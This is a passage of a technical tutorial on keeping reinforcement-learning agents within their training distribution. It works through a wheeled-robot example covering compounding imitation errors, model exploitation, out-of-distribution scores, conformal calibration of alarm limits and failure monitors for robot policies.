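# Keeping Reinforcement-Learning Agents Inside Their Training Distribution

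## How an agent leaves its training distribution, and where it can be stopped

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to choose actions that bring it reward. Researchers have applied it to games, robot arms, navigation and dialogue. The agent's learned parts are usually neural networks trained on data. These networks tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data, but their outputs can be badly wrong on other inputs, and the output itself may not show the error.

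An image classifier has the same weakness, but an agent, unlike a classifier, also influences its next input. One poor action can put the agent in a situation that its training data never covered, where its next action is likely to be worse. A mismatch between the training data and the inputs in use is usually called distribution shift. Methods for limiting it draw on statistics to measure how unusual an input is, and on control theory to keep a moving system within bounds.

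### A robot that must cross a room

A small wheeled robot must cross a living room from one door to the door opposite. Its *state* $s$ is its position, heading and speed at one moment. Its *action* $a$ is the pair of wheel speeds it sets for the next half-second. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is a number the designer attaches to each step, here a point for reaching the far door and a deduction for every bump. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one crossing.

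The *dynamics* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Nobody knows them exactly, so the engineers fit a *dynamics model* to recordings. If the robot steers by camera, the model usually works on a compressed version of the image, called a *latent state*, and is known as a *world model*. To make the recordings, a person drove the robot by remote control for 10,000 moves, mostly down the middle of the room. The distribution of states and actions in these recordings is $P(s,a)$.

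Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from a fixed dataset, write the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The floor and the motors fix $T$. The policy supplies the other factor at every step, so a new policy brings a new mix of states even if the room stays exactly as it was. A policy that is to beat the human driver must also act differently from the driver somewhere. Some shift comes with the wish for improvement.

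*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) counts a state-action pair as in distribution when $P(s,a) \ge c$, for some density level $c > 0$. The data do not determine $c$. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes the effect of different values on a simulated one-legged hopper. When $c was too low, the hopper fell over because its controller acted on wrong predictions. When $c$ was too high, it stood still, and at a value in between it hopped towards its target. The choice of $c$ also depends on the units of measurement. Recording a robot's position on the floor in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 10,000, so a value of $c$ is meaningful only for a particular dataset and scale.

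Density is also only a stand-in for accuracy, which is what the engineers care about. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an in-distribution input does not guarantee a correct prediction. They use the criterion because it is simple and has long been used in earlier work.

A model's predictions can be uncertain because the environment is random or because the model has too little data. Suppose the wheels slip at random on a worn patch of carpet in the middle of the room, and the driver crossed it 400 times. The model can learn how widely the slips vary, but more data won't help it predict which way the next one goes. This is aleatoric uncertainty. On a strip of polished floor beside the window, the log holds only two moves, so predictions there are poor, and more driving would improve them. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which *SeRO* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) defines as the kind that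 comes from insufficient knowledge about the data. A score that mixes the two would send the robot on a detour around the carpet, even though its predictions there are already as good as they can get.

### Small errors that compound

The simplest way to train the robot is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning in which the policy copies the driver's action in each recorded state. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes what can go wrong. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the driver visits, and a task lasts $T$ steps ($T$ is a number here, not the dynamics). The expected number of mistakes is $T\epsilon$ in the driver's states, but it can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$ in the states the policy itself reaches.

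With 100 steps per crossing and an error rate of one in a thousand, the robot would average 0.1 mistakes per crossing if no mistake affected later steps. But if a single wrong turn puts it beside the bookcase, where the driver never went, and it errs at every step from then on, a first mistake at step $t$ leads to $T-t+1$ mistakes in total. Adding up $\epsilon(T-t+1)$ over the crossing gives about $T^2\epsilon/2$, or 5 mistakes, which is within the bound of 10.

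Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy drives, the expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and the engineers retrain the policy on all the data gathered so far. The extra cost is then bounded by $uT\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ now measured on the policy's own states. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small if the driver can steer back to the middle in a few steps, but if a wrong turn ends at the bottom of a staircase, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which removes DAgger's advantage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training.

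*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later analysed policies that copy an expert by minimising the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. Such a policy's shortfall in reward grows only linearly with the length of the task if the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains the expert's policy, and every time step uses the same parameters. If the total reward per trajectory also has a fixed range, the shortfall need not grow at all. Results from a simulated walker and an Atari game were consistent with this analysis.

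For actions on a continuous scale, such as wheel speeds, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case, rather than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for smooth, deterministic copies of an expert, even in some systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In a simulation of one such system, sending no control signal eventually beat every learned policy, because the copies' own actions drove the system off course. Expert data that spread widely enough around the usual path avoid the problem, and in the simulations, committing to several actions at a time also helped.

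The walker in the tests by Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, and its errors did not grow rapidly. So the exponential result describes systems designed to be hard, and the $T^2\epsilon$ bound is also a worst case. Neither predicts how a particular robot will perform, but they do show that a low error rate on the driver's data is weak evidence of how a long drive will go.

### Model exploitation

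The robot can plan instead of copying the driver. It uses its dynamics model to predict the outcomes of 1,000 routes and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose the predictions are nearly right for the 990 routes that keep to the middle, but unreliable for the ten that pass behind the sofa. For one of those ten, the model wrongly predicts a gap in the sofa, which gives that route the highest predicted reward, so the robot takes it. This problem, called *model exploitation*, arises because a search for high predicted reward also favours routes whose reward the model overestimates. Such errors are easiest to find where data are thin.

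In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a small controller entirely inside a learned copy of a video game about dodging fireballs. They built the copy from 10,000 rounds of random play. In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that made fireballs vanish as they formed, which the real game does not allow. A "temperature" setting adds randomness to the copy's predictions. The scores below are average time steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

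| Temperature | In the learned copy | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | none | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored near-perfectly in the copy but did no better than random play in the game. The vanishing fireballs are a somewhat clearer example of exploitation than this result, because at low temperature the copy's monsters didn't fire, whatever the controller did. Planners produce similar results in physical tasks. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a common failure in the task of swinging a ball into a cup was a plan that moved the ball through the bottom of the cup.

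Even a good model can be exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable when some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. For finitely many states and actions and a rich enough set of policies, the paper proves that every model whose ranking of policies differs from the true one contains such a reversal, setting aside cases where all policies score the same. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem.

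The paper also bounds the size of a reversal, which is more useful to a builder than knowing that one exists. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $\gamma$ be the discount factor (the weight on reward one step later), and let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of next states. If one policy scores higher in the model and another scores higher in reality, the two gaps in score cannot both exceed $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, or about 10 steps of lookahead, the limit is 0.1 out of a possible total of 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 10 out of 100. Since $\delta$ is a maximum over all states and actions, one unvisited corner of the room is enough to make it large. Staying in distribution helps because policies that never enter the corner are not affected by its error, so their limit depends only on the smaller $\delta$ of the states and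 actions they reach.

By the same formula, short plans should be safer, and some evidence supports this. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated swinging-pendulum task, and suggests that this is probably because it uses a short prediction horizon and replans at every step. This result comes from one task and three training runs, and it does not show that longer plans are safe. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) notes that error can accumulate over longer plans even if each single-step prediction is accurate.

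### Changes the agent did not cause

A robot can leave its training distribution because someone moves an armchair into its path, or because a child picks it up and puts it down on its side. Kim and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot that never fell over in training. A person outside its field of view collides with it, and it lands on its back, where its walking policy is useless.

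An agent can do a lot to limit compounding errors and model exploitation, because in both cases its own actions take it outside its training data. It can prefer actions that lead back to familiar states and reject plans whose high scores are based on little data. It cannot control changes made by others, such as someone moving an armchair. At most, it can limit its exposure to them, for instance by keeping its distance from people, and respond sensibly afterwards.

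A density check also misses some changes. If somebody waxes the floor overnight, the robot's position, heading and speed take the same values as before, so $P(s,a)$ is just as high, but the robot's moves have different outcomes. To detect the change, the robot must compare where it expected to be with where it is.

### Why one-step caution is not enough

The obvious safeguard is to forbid any action with density below $c$. In the example of the polished strip by the window, the limit could be 20 of the 10,000 recorded moves. The robot next to the strip has two options.

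| Option | Recorded moves of this kind | Recorded moves for the most familiar action afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left, on to the strip | 60 | 2 |
| Drive straight on | 90 | 70 |

Both options pass the check. The driver turned left 60 times, but nearly always lifted the robot off when its wheels began to slide, and the recording ended there. A robot that turns left is taking a familiar action, but afterward it has no familiar action to take next. Kang calls such states *irrecoverable*, a term from control theory, and gives the example of a drone that flies straight on because no obstacle is in the next step, and is then too close to a tree to turn away.

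Each action should be scored by the lowest density the robot will have to accept later, assuming it then acts to keep that minimum as high as possible. The left turn scores 2 by this measure and fails. Calculating the score requires knowledge of where actions lead, which a density model lacks. Lyapunov density models are one way to include this knowledge in the score.

### The decisions in order

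To keep the robot near its training data, a builder first has to choose a score that rises as inputs move away from that data. One candidate is negative log density. Another is the disagreement among an ensemble of networks trained on the same task.

The designer must next choose between a hard constraint and a penalty. A constraint keeps the robot off the polished strip whatever lies beyond it, while a penalty lets the robot cross if the detour is long enough. The owner may want it to cross in that case, but crossing may also be how the robot ends up under the radiator.

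A planner can count the score against each candidate route when choosing between them. The score can also shape the policy during training, so that the finished robot needs no extra computation while it moves. A long-horizon constraint excludes irrecoverable states as well as unfamiliar ones. A filter between a finished policy and the motors changes only the actions that would break the constraint, which suits a builder who cannot retrain the policy.

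With any of these methods, the agent can run out of acceptable actions, for example when a child picks up the robot, so the builder needs a fallback. A robot on a carpet can stop and wait for help, but a drone in flight cannot, and may need to find its way back to familiar states, which SeRO retrains an agent to do.

The last step is testing, which cannot rely on the score alone because a learned score also depends on the training data. Kang notes that distribution shift can degrade the Lyapunov density model, even though the model is meant to prevent that shift. If the scores logged during the robot's first month all look safe, the robot may have stayed in the middle of the room, or the score may have been wrong near the window.

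## Scoring how unfamiliar a state is, and setting the limit

Designers mostly use one of four scores to recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs: the disagreement among models in an ensemble, the variance of a dropout network's predictions, the density under a generative model, or the distance to the training data in a learned feature space. All four can be computed before the robot moves, so a planner can compare routes the robot has not yet tried. Designers must also choose the limit beyond which a state counts as too unfamiliar.

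### Ensembles

Engineers train the networks of an *ensemble* from different starting weights, and often on different random samples of the data. Where data are plentiful, all the networks must fit them, so their predictions come out alike. Where data are missing, nothing holds the predictions together. For $B$ dynamics models $\hat f_1,\dots,\hat f_B$ with mean prediction $\bar f$, the score is the variance

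$$u(s,a)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\lVert \hat f_b(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose five models predict how far the robot will roll in the next half-second. In the middle of the room, they predict 50, 51, 49, 50 and 50 centimetres. On the polished strip by the window, where little data was recorded, they predict 50, 62, 41, 55 and 42. The mean is 50 in both places, but the variance is 0.4 in the middle and 62.8 on the strip. A single model could have predicted 50 in both places, which would have hidden this difference.

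Random slips on the worn carpet should not raise this score much, because 400 crossings are enough for all five models to learn the same average. Many dynamics models also predict a spread around the average. If the builder draws samples from every model and takes the variance of the whole pool, the score will include that randomness again.

An ensemble of $B$ networks needs $B$ times as much training and $B$ times as much computation per step. *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) reduces both by using a single network whose ten outputs, or heads, share all the earlier layers. Each head estimates the future reward of an action, and the variance across heads is the score. One version adds a fixed, untrained network to each head, which keeps the heads' estimates different where no data correct them.

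Networks of the same design, trained on similar data, can extrapolate in the same wrong way. If all five models predict 50 centimetres, as if the polished floor gripped like carpet, the score is low because their predictions agree.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each step. Engineers normally turn it off once training is over. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and pass the same input through the network $T$ times. The outputs $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$ differ, and their variance is the score:

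$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2}-\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big)^2 .$$

This method requires training and storing only one network, but that network has to run many times per decision. Sedlmeier and colleagues used 40 or 80 passes, whereas an ensemble of five networks needs five.

Dropout performed poorly in their tests. They trained agents to land a simulated rocket on a pad in the upper left of the screen, then moved the pad in five stages towards the lower right. They measured detection by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that were right and the share of OOD samples that raised an alarm. Ensembles did better the further the pad moved, reaching an F1 of 0.903. Dropout's results varied widely and were unrelated to how far the pad had moved. In another task, agents had to find a way between two rooms on a grid. As training went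 on, the gap between uncertainty about the training layout and uncertainty about a very different layout widened for the ensemble but not for dropout.

Both tasks are small, and the agents used a variant of dropout that learns its dropout rates. The method did better in a later comparison, described below.

### Density models

A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training data, whatever the task. One popular type, the normalising flow, is an invertible network $f$ that turns an input $x$ into noise $z=f(x)$ with a standard bell-shaped distribution $p_Z$. The density then follows exactly:

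$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z\big(f(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The determinant corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around $x$. The OOD score is $-\log p(x)$, and computing it takes one extra network and one pass. The score doesn't depend on disagreement among the five dynamics models, so it can in principle flag the polished floor even when their predictions agree.

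Density has failed as a measure of familiarity for images, because a model can give unfamiliar images higher densities than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They reported 3.464 bits per dimension for unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 for the house numbers, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number received a density about $2^{3300}$ times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The same thing happened with handwritten digits after training on pictures of clothing, and with two other types of generative model. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to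 the animals and vehicles.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on where samples fall in high dimensions. In a bell-shaped distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$ standard deviations away from it. An input at the centre therefore has a higher density than any real sample, yet is very unusual. The paper's test flags inputs whose log density is too far from the average in either direction, and it caught several of the failures from 2018.

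It can't catch foreign data whose densities look ordinary, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson pointed out in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). They found that the flows' layers had learned to predict pixels from neighbouring pixels. A flow trained only on clothing accurately filled in the hidden pixels of handwritten digits, because in both kinds of picture a pixel surrounded by black is usually black. Smooth, simple pictures are the easiest to fill in, and *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) also links low complexity to high density. A flow might therefore assign a very high density to the view from a robot's camera pressed against a blank wall. Detection improved when Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on high-level image features instead of pixels, which is a good reason to fit a density model to a latent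 state.

Even a perfect density model can rank states differently depending on the coordinates used to describe them. Changing the units preserves the order of the densities, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that other changes of coordinates can reverse it. Suppose the robot's recorded speeds have density 1 at 0.1 metres per second and density 2 at 0.8, so the fast speed looks more familiar. If we instead describe the same recordings by stopping distance, $d=v^2/2$ for a robot that brakes at one metre per second squared, the new density is the old density divided by $v$. This gives 10 for the slow speed and 2.5 for the fast one, so the slow speed now looks more familiar. For any continuous distribution of this kind, there is also a coordinate system in which every point has the same density, so neither low density nor the typicality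 test can pick out an anomaly.

A density score always contains an assumption about which coordinates matter, so the builder should choose them deliberately. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) noted that a region can have a very high density and still hold almost no probability if it is thin enough. They combined the density with an estimate of the number of directions in which the data vary locally, and matched or beat the best results from the same types of model. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) continues work on the problem.

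### Distance in a learned feature space

A trained policy already computes features of each input in its last hidden layer. Let $\phi(x)$ be those features, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be their mean and covariance over the training data. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$d^2(x)=\big(\phi(x)-\mu\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu\big).$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. If two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance for the first feature and 25 for the second.

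This score requires very little computation. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) added it, together with a check on the robot's planned actions, to two large robot policies. Preparation on the training data took about an hour for one of the tasks, and each decision took 1.3% and 2.2% longer.

A single mean and covariance describe the data as one cluster. If the owner had recorded the robot in two very different rooms, a point halfway between the two clusters could count as close to the training data, although no recording lies near it. Measuring the distance to the nearest recorded examples avoids this, but the robot then has to store and search them. The features can also omit relevant information. A network that learned to steer from a driver who ignored the colour of the floor may produce the same features for a dry floor and a wet one, in which case no distance between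 features will separate them.

### Detectors for agents, and the dispute over what they should detect

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) compared nine detectors on four simulated control tasks. They trained an agent on each task, then changed the physics at a random moment in an episode by making the body heavier, distorting the agent's actions or pushing a limb. Their own detector draws 200 predictions from each of five dynamics models and compares them with what happened. The score is high if even the closest prediction is far off.

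The figures below are AUCs for large disturbances. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The variance row comes from a separate comparison of ways to compute a score from the same five models.

| Score | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density (mixture of bell curves) | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
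| Distance to nearest training data | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Variance of the ensemble's predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Prediction error of the ensemble | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The variance of the ensemble did no better than chance on two tasks. Haider and colleagues conjecture that the models often make similar, confident and wrong predictions in disturbed states. That is plausible, but the test was also hard for this score. If a push changes what an action does in a familiar state, the five models should agree, because they have plenty of undisturbed data about that state. The variance also came from pooled samples, so it included ordinary randomness. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well disagreement detects new states.

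Density scores failed for a different reason, which was clearest when the disturbances were only 1%. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they had AUCs of 0.25 and 0.27, well below chance. In every episode, the agent moves briefly into a stable position and then stays there. The opening movement is normal but makes up little of the data, so it scored as more anomalous than the disturbed steps that came later. A living-room robot's first move out of a doorway would look anomalous for the same reason.

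Prediction error was the most accurate score in the table, but it is poorly suited to prevention because it requires the actual next state, which is only available after the robot has moved. If a planner used its own predicted state instead, it would be checking the model against itself. Prediction error suits a monitor, which can use it to detect changes such as a floor waxed overnight.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as OOD. Sedlmeier and colleagues call a state-action pair OOD if training did not include it. Haider and colleagues reserve the term for a severe change in the task that alters where actions lead, and they argue that noisy sensors, the usual test in earlier work, are not enough. The waxed floor is therefore in distribution for Sedlmeier and colleagues and OOD for Haider and colleagues. The reverse is true of the polished strip by the window, which has been there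 all along.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, try to cover both cases by judging transitions, the steps from one state to the next. Let $T_t$ be the transition probabilities that the agent met in training. A step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ under the policy's action is OOD if

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{T_t}[s]\neq s_2\Big)>\delta ,$$

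in other words, if the state that follows is unlikely to be the one that training would lead the agent to expect. Taken literally this does not work for continuous states, because the next state practically never equals the average exactly. What does the work is their detector. It consists of five networks that compress the next state and rebuild it with the current state as a hint. The error in rebuilding is large for steps that training rarely or never included.

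Their definition also counts a step as OOD when its outcome is highly random, even if the agent has seen that step many times, so the robot would raise an alarm on the worn carpet. This may suit an owner who wants a warning whenever the robot's next position is hard to predict, but not a builder who only wants to keep the robot near its training data.

On four simulated tasks, the detector had overall AUCs between 0.76 and 0.88, higher than four rivals on every task. These overall figures are not fully comparable, because some rivals were run only on the tests they were designed for. The separate results are more informative, and show that a detector based on Monte Carlo dropout can work for unfamiliar states but is poor at detecting unfamiliar physics. It scored 0.76 to 0.88 on rarely visited states, close to the new detector's 0.77 to 0.94 and ahead of it on one task, but only 0.38 to 0.67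 when gravity, mass or similar settings changed.

### Failure detection for large robot policies

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers usually try to predict whether a robot using such a model will fail at its task. This overlaps with OOD detection but differs from it, because a robot may fold a towel correctly from a starting position it has never seen, or drop a familiar cup. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses classifiers to identify seven kinds of change in the input and a separate predictor for failure.

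*SAFE* (2025) trains its detector on recorded attempts that people have labelled as successes or failures, then tests it on new tasks. Collecting failures is expensive and sometimes dangerous. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses only successful attempts and compares nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill.

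The most reliable score came from a flow. Xu and colleagues turned each observation into noise $z$ and used $\lVert z\rVert^2$ as the score, leaving out the correction for stretching, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues in 2018 partly supported this choice. The noise term alone mostly behaved as hoped, and the stretching term produced the high density of the house-number images. But when they built a flow with the same stretching everywhere, so that only the noise term could differ between images, the house numbers still received higher density. Leaving out the correction worked in Xu and colleagues' robot experiments, but nothing guarantees that it will work in general.

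Random network distillation came next. It trains a network $f_\theta$ to copy the outputs of a fixed random network $f_R$ on the training data, and the score is the squared error $\lVert f_R(x)-f_\theta(x)\rVert^2$. The copy is accurate near the training data and usually poor elsewhere, so the score tends to be higher for unfamiliar states. Both this score and the flow-based score need little extra computation. The flow took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for a method that samples 256 action plans and checks whether successive plans agree.

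Accuracy was moderate, at about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes correctly passed. These figures use whichever unfamiliarity score worked best in each setting, which a builder would not know in advance.

Seligmann and colleagues' feature distance often gave early warnings, particularly when a policy kept retrying the same movement. It missed many failures in which the robot moved jerkily, so they added a consistency check. Their policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first part and plan again, and the check compares the overlapping parts of successive plans. With one of the two policies on a kitchen task, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.99 for the consistency check, 0.62 for the distance and 0.74 for the two combined. On most other tasks the combination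 was close to the better of the two, and it was the more dependable choice overall.

Neither check detects a robot that shows no uncertainty as it stops in the wrong place or ignores its instruction. To catch robots that stop making progress, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that also shows video of the robot to a vision-language model and asks whether the task is progressing.

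### A price or a limit

A builder can charge for unfamiliarity or forbid it. With a soft price, the planner maximises reward minus a weighted score,

$$\sum_t \big[r_t-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

and with a hard limit it maximises $\sum_t r_t$ over the plans in which $u(s_t,a_t)\le q$ at every step.

Suppose the robot earns 6 more points of reward by crossing the polished strip than by taking the detour. Crossing takes two steps, each with an unfamiliarity score of 4, while the detour scores almost nothing. At $\lambda=0.5$ the penalty for crossing is 4 points, so the robot crosses. At $\lambda=1$ the penalty is 8 points and the robot takes the detour, unless the owner raises the reward for a quick delivery enough to outweigh the penalty. With a limit of $q=3$ the robot never crosses, because each step on the strip scores above the limit.

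The weight $\lambda$ converts the score into units of reward, so it needs retuning when either the reward or the score changes. The penalty also adds up over steps, so eighty steps with a score of 0.1 are penalized as much as the two steps on the strip, though they may be far less dangerous. And where the model is wrong, it can overestimate the reward by enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. A limit prevents this as long as the score is right. But it treats a score of 2.9 the same as 0, and it can leave the robot with no permitted action. The two also work well together, with a penalty for moderate scores and a limit above them.

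The simulated hopper, which either fell over or did not move, showed that a limit set by feel can be too loose or too strict. Sedlmeier and colleagues set theirs at the mean score for familiar states plus one standard deviation. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of them lie above the limit and raise false alarms. Haider and colleagues tried both the mean and the maximum score on held-out familiar data. The maximum gave an F1 of 0.92 on Cartpole but only 0.60 on HalfCheetah, where the mean gave 0.83. They attribute the drop to HalfCheetah's longer episodes. Its five held-out episodes contain 5,000 steps rather than 1,000 or fewer, and the maximum tends to rise with the number of scores, so a limit set this way depends on how much data is held out.

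### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets the limit at a rank instead, and the rank comes with a known false-alarm rate. Take $n=99$ scores from familiar situations that played no part in training, and sort them. Now a new familiar score arrives. If all 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new one has the same chance of landing in each of the 100 places. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha=0.05$, the limit is the score at rank

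$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 100\times 0.95\rceil=95,$$

the 95th smallest. The new score exceeds it only by landing in one of the top five places, which happens 5% of the time. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. At least 19 scores are necessary for a 5% rate, and with exactly 19 the limit is the largest.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and any one set of 99 can easily produce a true rate of 3% or 7%. It also measures only false alarms. A score that was random noise would pass the same calibration but detect only 5% of unfamiliar states.

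Prashant and colleagues go further and claim a guaranteed rate of true detections. But they calibrate only on data from the training environment, which can't establish how large the errors will be in an untried one. As they describe it, $\delta=0.05$ puts the limit near the bottom of the familiar errors, with about 95% above it. If unfamiliar steps have errors at least as large as familiar ones, each network will flag at least 95% of the unfamiliar steps, but also about 95% of the familiar ones. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces the false alarms, which the authors acknowledge are frequent, but it also weakens the guarantee, because a detection then needs five large errors instead of one.

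A more common mistake is to calibrate on single steps. Suppose each step of a crossing has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one alarm in 100 steps is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994 .$$

The robot would stop on almost every crossing of an ordinary room. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but the builder doesn't know by how much. It is better to record 99 complete crossings, take the highest score from each, and use the 95th smallest of those scores as the limit. This calibrates the limit on whole crossings rather than single steps, so at most 5% of familiar crossings raise any alarm.

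A single limit for the whole crossing has to be high enough for the least familiar moment of a normal run, such as the move out of the doorway, so it is too lax for the rest. Xu and colleagues let the limit vary with time. At each step it is the mean score $\mu_t$ of the successful calibration runs plus a margin $h_t$, and they choose the margins so that a new successful run stays below the limit throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This requires runs that go through the same phases at about the same time. Seligmann and colleagues kept a constant limit because some of their tasks varied too much in length.

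All of this assumes that the robot's later runs resemble the calibration runs. If they don't, the detector can raise false alarms or fail to warn in time. When Xu and colleagues moved a camera during simulated tasks, limits set from ordinary runs still worked. But on the real robots, with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, the same procedure sometimes flagged nearly every successful attempt as a failure. Recalibrating in each new setting helped, but it requires successful runs from that setting. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that changes to the images or the wording of instructions made alarms come late or not at all. Training the detector on deliberately altered images and instructions made it more reliable.

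### When the agent's behaviour depends on the limit

The guarantee still holds if an alarm only stops the robot. Until the first alarm, the robot behaves exactly as it would without a monitor, so its crossings remain comparable with the calibration crossings.

The limit is less reliable when a planner uses it to choose a route. Suppose the planner considers 1,000 routes, 100 of them unfamiliar, and the score wrongly places 2% of the unfamiliar ones, or two routes, within the limit. If the dynamics model overestimates the reward of those two, the planner picks one of them, so a 2% error rate can send the robot down an unfamiliar route every time. Calibration runs by a human driver don't reveal this problem, because the driver wasn't searching for high predicted reward.

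The limit also changes where the robot goes. If the limit turns it back from the polished strip, the robot may take a path beside the bookcase that appears in none of the 99 crossings. The builder can collect new crossings with the limit switched on and calibrate again, but the new limit changes the robot's behaviour again. Eventually the builder has to freeze both the planner and the limit, run fresh crossings, and count how often the alarms and predictions are wrong.

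Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, gives up exchangeability and corrects the limit during use. After each crossing it updates the error rate that sets the limit:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if crossing $t$ raised an alarm and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.01$, an alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which raises the limit. A crossing without an alarm increases $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so it takes 19 of them to offset one alarm.

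Adding up the updates over $N$ crossings shows that the share of crossings with an alarm differs from $\alpha$ by exactly $|\alpha_{N+1}-\alpha_1|/(\eta N)$. The rule never raises an alarm when $\alpha_t$ is below 0 and always raises one when it is above 1, so $\alpha_t$ cannot move far outside that range. The difference is therefore at most about 0.1 after 1,000 crossings and 0.01 after 10,000, regardless of how the robot behaves or how its surroundings change.

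Xu and colleagues suggest that adjusting the error rate during use might improve their detector. For an OOD alarm, however, the rule can suppress most alarms while the robot's surroundings are still unfamiliar. If the owner moves house, every crossing of the new living room at first raises an alarm, and every alarm raises the limit. Soon only 5% of crossings raise an alarm, though the robot may have learned nothing about the new floor. One remedy is to update the limit only after crossings that a person has judged to be familiar, but this takes up that person's time.

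## Adding an uncertainty cost to a planner

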